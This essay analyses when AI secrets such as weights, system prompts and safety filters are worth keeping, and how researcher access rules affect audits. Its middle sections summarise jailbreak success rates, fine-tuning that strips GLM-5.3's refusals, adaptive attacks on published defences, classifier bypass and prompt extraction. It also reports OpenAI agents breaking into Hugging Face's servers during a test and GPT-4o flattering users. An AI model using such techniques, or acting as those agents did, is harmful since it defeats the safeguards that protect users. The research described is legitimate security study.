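These averages leave out deterrence. Suppose a successful attack is worth 50 to most attackers but 200 to one of them, perhaps a foreign government or a researcher who wants recognition. While the design is secret, only that attacker has a reason to try. If one ordinary attacker comes along each week, and the determined one publishes the attack after 20 weeks, secrecy has stopped 20 attacks from happening in that time. If the owner has used the time to repair the system, those attacks may never happen. Otherwise, they have only been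 postponed. If the determined attacker never publishes, the others stay away, but the determined one can keep exploiting the system without the owner knowing.

If the owner can change the secret, however, each change raises the cost of the next attack back to 100, as when Swire's landowner digs a new pit. This is why a stolen key does much less lasting damage than a stolen design.

Data on real attacks also suggest that publishing a flaw mainly changes the timing of attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on publicly disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Attacks on the publicly disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. According to an LSE blog post on the research, they also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same for both groups. The researchers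 infer that public disclosure led defenders to install countermeasures faster.

### Four questions to ask about a secret

These arguments suggest a short test for any secret. The test would give different results for a model's weights, system prompts and safety filters. The table applies it to three older examples.

| Question | Encryption key | Troopship's route | Design of popular software |
|---|---|---|---|
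| Can the owner replace it after a leak? | Yes, quickly | Yes, until the enemy reaches the ship | Only slowly and at great cost |
| Can attackers probe it repeatedly? | Yes, but there are too many keys to try | Rarely, and at some risk | Yes, cheaply, on their own copies |
| Does publication help other attackers? | Only against whatever that key protects | Only against that voyage | Yes, against every copy |
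| Do defenders gain from openness? | No | Hardly at all | Yes, if people examine it and the owner makes repairs |

The key and the route are worth hiding. The software's owner may still hide its design, but should build the other defences on the assumption that attackers will learn it.

A newly discovered flaw is harder to classify. Publishing it helps attackers immediately, but it helps defenders only once they can install a repair or protect themselves some other way. Bellovin and Bush therefore supported the custom of privately warning the manufacturer a short but reasonable time before publication. The deadline matters because a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely may never fix it, as Anderson's experience with vendors suggests.

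## What secrecy protects in a deployed model

The answers to the four questions differ between parts of a deployed model. The table covers three secrets that providers often defend on safety grounds.

| Question | Weights | System prompt | Filters outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner replace it after a leak? | No, the copy keeps working | In minutes, but the same method may extract the new one | Usually quickly |
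| Can attackers probe it repeatedly? | Queries reveal very little of it, and break-ins are risky | Yes, for the price of a question | Yes, until the provider closes their accounts |
| Does publication help other attackers? | Yes, permanently | Slightly, unless the prompt contains passwords | Yes, until the provider repairs the filter |
| Do defenders gain from openness? | Yes, if they can run and adapt the model | Yes, users can check the model's instructions | Yes, if the provider acts on what people find |

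The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights. But keeping them secret improves safety less as the model ages, because other companies publish the weights of models that are nearly as good.

### What a thief could do with the weights

Someone who uses a provider's model to plan a crime has to send each request to the provider's servers, and the provider can block it, close the account and call the police. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic couldn't have seen those requests if Claude had been running on the users' own computers.

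Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users, improve the safeguards on copies or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The same applies when weights are stolen, and the developer may not know about the theft.

A thief could also train the model further to undo its refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, so tests on open models give a fair idea of what to expect from stolen ones.

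OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used practice exercises in breaking into systems. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. The test measured the harm a model could do once an attacker had removed its safeguards, but not how well the safeguards would have resisted the attacker.

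By 2026 open models had become much better at hacking. In its July tests, AISI found that safeguards barely hindered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, but a few retries overcame the refusal. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, refused none of the offensive tasks set by the security firm Irregular, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

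Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and reported that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). According to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a false pretext worked in 64% of cases, interfering with the model's reasoning in 92%, and altering the weights in 100%. Only the third method necessarily requires access to the weights.

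The alteration took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of harmful requests in three standard tests, an average of about 6%, which is the figure given in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The altered model did as well as the original on scientific questions and scored only a few percent lower on some of the hacking tests.

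Fasano and colleagues contrast this with Claude, which resisted the attacks in their tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Claude's training deserves less credit than the comparison suggests. Tom's Hardware notes that the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. Outsiders can't alter Claude because they don't have its weights. If someone stole the weights, a similar alteration might well work.

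Running a stolen model takes expensive equipment. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, leaving no room for the calculations. A criminal could not run it on a laptop, but could run it on a rented server.

Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection than training a model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, but could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This method would be harder to apply to hacking, because hacking skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

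### How long the advantage lasts

For an ordinary criminal, a stolen model is worth having only while it is better than the best model he can download. If open models lag by L months and he steals a model a months after its release, the theft gives him an advantage of about

L − a months

and none once a exceeds L. The calculation assumes that open models catch up at the usual rate and that the thief doesn't improve what he stole.

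Several organisations have estimated L. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. AISI put the lag on hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, gives Epoch AI's own estimate for hacking.

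| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months, from release dates |
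| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

With a lag of four to seven months, a criminal who steals a model one month after its release gains three to six months. If he steals it six months after release, he gains one month at most. If he steals it three months before release, he gains seven to ten months, so unreleased models need the most protection.

These estimates are rough. AISI's simulated network took 32 steps to complete but had no staff defending it, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the separate tasks. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 index points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models that spring, was 148 to 159, which overlaps with its range of 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

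Benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applied to Epoch AI's figure of four months, the gap would be closer to eight. The post acknowledges that private tests may understate open models' performance, because people often run the tests through outside hosting companies, where open models may perform worse.

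On some hacking tests, Chinese models have almost caught up with restricted American ones. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on flaws in Google Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only a few months earlier and kept from general release because of its hacking abilities, managed 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, so this kind of test suited it. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 longer scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, from the Russian site The Geek, reports a much smaller gap in tests by the company Vals, where an open DeepSeek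 model scored 73% and an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners scored 81%.

### Whether defenders use the time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a similar effort on a smaller scale, in which Z.ai withheld the model's weights for two weeks while security partners tested it. A company can repair its own website in two weeks, but software makers can rarely get an update to all their users that quickly.

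Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish security repairs in the source code before they ship them to users. GLM-5.3 used these repairs to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Users were still exposed even though the developers had already written the repairs. Developers who take weeks to ship an update therefore lose part of the time that secret weights were supposed to give them.

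That month also brought a series of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the month had come to mark when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. He thought people were probably working faster behind the scenes to patch the internet. The disclosures alone can't show whether AI had helped attackers or defenders more, or whether either had used open models.

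### The case for publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights helps defenders in ways that theft doesn't, because a thief normally keeps the weights or sells them to other criminals. A hospital or university can download an open model, run it without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to its own work and rely on it not to change. AISI lists these benefits and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights.

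A provider's filters often can't distinguish an attacker from someone studying an attack, and a defender can't switch them off in an emergency. The strongest example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a test that had gone wrong. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. The company used open models for the investigation, including GLM-5.2.

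That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. The signatories accepted that such models have "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic didn't sign. Its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, later said that open weights carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Mazin Gilbert, who runs a foundation for open AI software, replied that people can fix the flaws in open models because they can see those flaws.

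Gilbert's argument works better for source code than for weights. A programmer can read faulty code and correct the line. Researchers can run experiments on a model's 320 billion weights, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. If the developer publishes a safer version, people who want the old one will keep it.

In AISI's tests, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are low enough that a small company could check its own network, but also that a criminal could attack dozens. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI doubts that defenders will keep up. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

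Whether a developer should publish weights therefore depends on the model. OpenAI had good reason to think gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do. Z.ai had less reason to think this about GLM-5.3, which was better at hacking than any other open-weight model.

### What the law requires of companies that hold weights

Since terms of service don't stop intruders, a provider has to protect its weights with technical and physical defenses. RAND's 2024 study set a security level for each of its five classes of attacker. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the top state operations. RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5 and that companies would need government help to do so.

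Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems where it keeps its weights. At one megabyte per second, a 320-gigabyte file would take almost four days to copy, which would give staff time to notice.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and non-state groups, and adopt measures to do so. These include encrypting stored weights and restricting who can access them.

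The code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This follows the same logic as the calculation above, since stealing such a model gives an attacker little he couldn't get for free. The exemption could be too broad, though, if the exempted model is weaker overall than the downloadable one but better at something dangerous.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer with modest precautions can comply by describing them honestly and keeping to them. Developers may also black out details if publishing them would weaken their security. They must report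 the theft of a model's weights to the state if it results in death or injury, so a theft that causes no known harm may stay private.

### Why a system prompt shouldn't have to be secret

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included leaked system prompts in its 2025 list for language models. But the entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, states that a prompt "should not be considered a secret" and shouldn't serve as a security control. On this view, a leak only exposes a mistake the operator has already made, such as storing a password in the prompt or letting the model decide who may see a customer's records.

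One of OWASP's examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt states a $5,000 daily transfer limit. OWASP warns that someone who reads the prompt could get around the limit. That would be possible if only the model enforced it, since a customer might persuade the model to make an exception. If the bank's payment software checks every transfer, knowing the limit doesn't help a customer exceed it. The customer could also discover the limit by trying to send $6,000, and OWASP itself notes that people can work out most of a chatbot's restrictions by using it.

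A leaked prompt can still help an attacker choose a target. If it names the type of database behind a tool, he knows which attacks to try first. The operator should leave that name out if the model doesn't need it.

Researchers who study extraction make stronger claims. Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker who learns that a model gives fuller answers in an "educational context" can present a request as educational. Sahu and colleagues say attackers can use leaked prompts to plan more precise attacks. Both claims are plausible, but the two papers' experiments measure how often prompts leak, not whether leaked prompts make later attacks more successful. To find out, researchers could have two groups attack the same chatbot, show its prompt to only one group, and compare how many attempts each group needs to succeed.

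Even without that experiment, there is a limit to how much secrecy can help, because prompts are easy to extract. Suppose an attack takes 20 attempts without the prompt and ten with it. An attacker who can extract the prompt in five questions needs 15 attempts in total, five more than if the operator had published it. Extraction often takes fewer than five questions. The operator may gain more from the chance to notice the extraction attempt than from the delay.

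Sahu and colleagues mention one secret that may belong in a prompt: a hidden token that helps the operator detect prompt injection. If the token appears somewhere it shouldn't, the operator knows that someone has interfered with the model. The token is more like a key than a design, because software can insert a new random one into every conversation, and extracting one reveals nothing useful about the next.

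OWASP's advice concerns security, so an operator can follow it and still want to keep a prompt secret from competitors. Publishing a valuable procedure could cost the operator sales without making any user less safe.

### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. The published prompts have not always included the instructions for tools such as web search. Businesses that use Claude through the API decide whether to publish their own prompts.

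xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025 after a scandal. Grok had started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and promised to put its prompts online so that the public could review every change. In July, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, people could see that xAI had removed a line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The public record helped them compare the company's explanation with what it had done.

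No public evidence shows that publishing prompts made these companies' models easier to jailbreak, and Anthropic continued the practice with later models. This is weak evidence that published prompts give attackers little help, because nobody knows how the same models would have fared with secret prompts. Anthropic also knew that people would read its prompts, so it had good reason to put its important protections elsewhere. An operator that published a prompt containing passwords would be handing those passwords to attackers.

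Readers of a published prompt also have to trust the company, because they can't tell from the text alone whether it is complete or still in use. They can check by extracting the prompt from the model and comparing the two, as Zheng and colleagues did with Grok. A ban on prompt extraction would forbid this check even though the company has published the prompt.

### Filters that attackers haven't seen

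Like the banks' PIN processors, a filter may look strong only because few people have tried to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing against a fixed set of known attacks. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers competing for prize money beat every defence they faced.

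The team's results for a defence called MELON give some idea of how much secrecy adds. MELON compares what an AI agent does with and without the user's instructions, to detect whether the agent is following instructions from elsewhere. An attack designed without knowledge of this method succeeded about 76% of the time, while one designed with that knowledge succeeded about 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Secrecy is worth having as an extra layer, but a defence that still fails about three times in four is not much use by itself.

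Anthropic, by contrast, published the general method behind its "constitutional classifiers" in early 2025. These are filters trained on artificial examples, which a model generates from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic reported that the method had cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Participants could read how the filter worked, but after about 3,700 hours of combined effort, four of the 339 had passed all eight levels.

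The attackers still didn't have the filter's own weights, and Davies and colleagues at AISI later tested how much protection that gives. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that learned only whether the filter had flagged each request. The attack got past Anthropic's classifiers and the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. So a provider can hide a filter's design, weights and scores and still reveal enough through its decisions for an attacker to get past it.

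But the attack set off the filter many times before it succeeded, so Davies and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across requests instead of judging each one alone. If an attack needs 10,000 flagged requests and the provider closes any account after ten, the attacker needs 1,000 accounts, each of which costs money and may expose him. If he had a copy of the filter, he could do the whole search on his own computer, and the provider would see only the final request. The main benefit of keeping a filter's weights secret is that attackers have to test their attacks where the provider can see them.

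## What the bans cost outside researchers

Academics, journalists and auditors, like attackers, have to test a model where its provider can see them. They usually do this under their own names, and their methods often resemble an attacker's, so a provider that watches for attacks will notice them too and may close their accounts.

### Rules for competitors that also catch auditors

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the rules of 30 developers. Six banned using their models' output to train other models and another 16 banned building a competing service, so 22 of the 30 had some rule aimed at rivals. The wording of the terms may also cover the work of auditors, even though they aren't rivals.

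Suppose an academic wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse loan advice to people with foreign names. She writes a script that asks the same question 5,000 times with different names. Her work doesn't compete with anyone, but if she uses a consumer account, the script may break the rule against automated access. If she trains a small program to sort the answers by tone, she may break a ban as broad as Microsoft's, which covers "any AI technology". If she suspects hidden instructions are the cause and asks the model for them, the provider could accuse her of trying to discover a component.

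Longpre and Appel (2025) say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that broad readings of two of these clauses, on reverse engineering and automatic data collection, can deter people from looking for flaws. A court might well read the clauses more narrowly, but the provider interprets them before a court does.

Copyright owners, who may need a model's output as evidence, also face obstacles. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used its output in intellectual-property litigation. The image generator Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues regard such terms as a way to deter research into copying.

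### Losing an account

A provider can suspend an account without proving a breach or a loss. Suspension can be worse for a researcher than paying modest damages, because the researcher may need the same account for several other projects.

Reid Southen, a film artist, found in tests that Midjourney produced images very close to existing ones. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, say that suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and that bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. They also know of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research, but withhold most details to keep the researchers anonymous.

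In early 2024, researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for action against their accounts. Anthropic's consumer terms now also allow appeals. But an appeal normally goes to the company that closed the account, and outsiders can't check how it decides.

Outside researchers also can't tell how often companies enforce these rules. According to Klyman, ten of 14 developers had disclosed some general information about enforcement by May 2024, and eight had said whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had never taken action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

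### How much research the bans prevent

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment discourages people from doing something useful, whether or not anyone would have punished them. Longpre and colleagues describe several forms of it. Some researchers wait for others to try a method first, then do only what those people did without being punished. Others study milder problems, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images, or share their results only with close contacts. Longpre and Appel add that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

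The evidence for these effects is thin. Longpre and colleagues drew their observations from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and they don't estimate how many projects researchers dropped. They acknowledge that these discussions left out people the rules had deterred altogether, so they may have missed the researchers who were most affected. According to Klyman's earlier post of the same title, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for better protection. The signatures show widespread concern, but they don't measure how many researchers abandoned studies. Longpre and colleagues cite a more direct figure for social media, from a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit.

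People have published a great deal of research that the terms appear to forbid. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about 20 papers on attacks that outsiders developed against released models, and say that OpenAI's enforcement is often lax. The teams that later extracted system prompts and whole books from commercial models also published under their own names. The bans haven't stopped established research groups, but they may matter more to a student or freelance journalist who has one account and no lawyer.

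A better study would survey people who considered testing a model and decided against it. Researchers could also compare how often people studied a company's models before and after the company relaxed its rules, although the models' popularity and price would also affect the numbers.

When research does stop, the provider loses as well, since it hears of fewer flaws like the one Dropbox found in OpenAI's filter.

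### What a safe harbour would protect

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises, which they call a legal and a technical safe harbour.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their access as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no circumvention claim, and waive any terms that forbade the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise those researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to use possible harm to its interests as a reason to restrict research. Researchers need both safe harbours, because a promise not to sue would not help them much if they could no longer log in.

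In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had put in scope, avoid disrupting them and report any flaw promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith. The protection would depend on what a researcher had done, so a criminal couldn't get it just by claiming to do research. It also wouldn't cover crimes, and in some countries it can be illegal to generate certain images even as a test.

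These conditions come from ordinary security research and don't suit some kinds of extraction. A strict reading would have required Nasr and colleagues to stop as soon as they found personal information in ChatGPT's output, so they would never have learned how common it was. A 90-day delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but much less sense when a journalist discovers that a chatbot has instructions to protect its owner. The proposal covers research into how a system behaves, which may not include calculating its hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to do that, but researchers without permission might get no protection.

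In March 2024 several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, offered safe harbours, but mostly for traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, who thought the scope was still unclear. None of the seven companies they examined fully exempted researchers from its rules.

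A year later, Longpre and Appel were still asking providers for a safe harbour. They also wanted companies to accept anonymous reports and to extend bug bounties, the rewards for reporting security flaws, to other kinds of flaws. Their post summarises a paper by 34 authors whose affiliations include Google and Microsoft. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a central organisation that would pass each report to every company affected. Someone who found a jailbreak that worked on four companies' models would then not have to negotiate with each company separately.

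### Telling researchers from attackers

Providers can object that they see a user's prompts but not the reason for them, and a jailbreak looks the same whether a criminal or a professor types it. Longpre and colleagues accept that this is the main difficulty with protecting researchers' accounts. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, people trying to copy its model would make the same claim, as some already have to Anthropic.

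Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities and non-profits approve researchers. Each institution would get its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The proposal meets much of the providers' objection, since an attacker would also have to deceive the institution, and the company could trace any abuse to one set of keys. But a freelance journalist may not belong to any suitable institution, and a company could choose a few friendly partners and leave out its critics. Companies that ran their own access programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

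Some companies may prefer researchers to give notice before a test. That is reasonable when surprise doesn't affect the result. For example, a provider can watch a team try to extract part of a model's weights without affecting the calculation. But notice can distort an audit of ordinary behaviour, because a provider that knows which account belongs to the auditor can change what that account receives. The provider may do this to be helpful, for example by switching off a filter, but the auditor would then be measuring a product the public doesn't use. A researcher could avoid this by signing up under a false name, as restaurant critics do when they book, but that might break the terms and weaken her position in court.

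As a compromise, the researcher could file her plan with a university in advance and show it to the provider only if the provider suspended her account. The provider could then check that the plan predated the suspension and matched her queries. She would still lose some time, but the provider would not know about the audit in advance.

### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Researchers have also asked the US government for protection from section 1201, the anti-circumvention law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, supported an exemption for good-faith research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, such as tests for bias. They feared that a researcher might break the law by opening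 a new account after a ban, getting around a query limit, or wording a prompt to defeat a safeguard.

Shira Perlmutter, who then ran the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that an exemption wouldn't remove the obstacles the researchers described, because providers control closed platforms and can suspend users regardless of section 1201. She cited Longpre and colleagues' own paper, which says that legal safe harbours don't prevent suspensions.

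She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. Most district courts have held that someone who logs in with a valid password doesn't bypass the password system, even if they weren't authorised to use that password. The statute describes access controls that require the user to supply something, so a query limit doesn't qualify, because it only requires the user to stop sending queries. She thought that if the research did otherwise violate copyright law, all four factors that courts consider would favour fair use.

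The Office said it was not judging the value of the research. Suzy Wilson, an Office official, said that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on these requests, would have supported an exemption similar to the existing one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

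The refusal gave researchers part of what they wanted, because anyone sued under section 1201 for an unusual prompt can now cite the Office's reasoning, as Pathway did. An exemption would have protected them more firmly against that claim, but not against claims for breach of contract or unauthorised access.

The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Office has reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions. The Office intends to recommend renewing all of them except the exemption for repairing medical devices, so the one for security research can continue without a new dispute. On 28 October 2026, the Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions and one disputed renewal into ten classes. Supporters of the proposed classes had until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22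 February 2027. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### What extraction has told the public

In February 2025 users found that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 contained an instruction to ignore sources which said that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this. He blamed an employee who had added the instruction without approval, and said xAI had removed it. He also said the company deliberately left its prompts open to users. Because users could read the prompt, they knew that someone had asked for a bias in Musk's favour. Tests of Grok's answers might have shown the bias, but it could have come from the training data.

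Reading a system prompt can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that it had begun to praise even terrible ideas. People extracted the system prompt before and after OpenAI tried to correct the problem. OpenAI had first told the model to match the user's "vibe", then changed the prompt to tell it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". OpenAI soon withdrew the whole update and publicly blamed the problem mostly on changes in training, including the use of users' thumbs-up ratings. Someone who had read only the two prompts would have overestimated how much the old instruction mattered.

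The third case involved text stored in a model's weights rather than its system prompt. In November 2025 Richard Weiss, an independent researcher, noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 kept producing parts of the same long document about its character and values. Claude had learned the document in training, so Weiss reconstructed it by comparing many outputs and keeping the text they agreed on. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed within days that Anthropic had trained the model on a real document and that most of the extracted text was faithful to it. The extraction gave the public an early look at the document, which Askell said the company already intended to publish in full. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude.

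Readers could trust what Weiss and the Grok users found largely because the companies confirmed it. Without that confirmation, people might still be arguing about whether the text was real. These cases were also unusually revealing, since most extracted prompts show little more than which tools a chatbot has and how polite it should be.

### Evaluators whom the company lets in

Companies can also invite outsiders in. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in its work, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

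People with this kind of access could answer questions that an ordinary user can't. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider doesn't know whether the model declined, a filter blocked the prompt or the website hid the answer. Longpre and colleagues say researchers often need logits, a version of the model from before its safety training, and a copy that doesn't change during the study. An evaluator inside the company could examine all of these, along with unreleased models and records of how people use the released ones, if the company agreed. With the usage records, the evaluator could count how often a model reproduces a novel for ordinary customers, while an outsider can show only that it is able to.

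The company has more control over these evaluators than over its critics. A voluntary pledge lets the company decide whom to admit and what to show them, unless it gives those decisions to someone else. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies may favour researchers who share their values. Longpre and Appel class research under contract to a provider as "second-party" work, which is not fully independent. An embedded evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement would probably also count as second-party, even if she criticised the company in private.

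A law like Illinois's requires companies to have an audit, but it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending the developer. An audit also covers fixed questions on a fixed date. xAI's instruction about Musk and Trump was in a prompt that an employee could change in minutes, so an annual audit could easily have missed it.

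Evaluators inside a company and users outside it can check each other's findings. If an embedded evaluator reported that a chatbot had no political instructions, a user could check the report by asking the chatbot for its prompt, but that might violate the terms of service.
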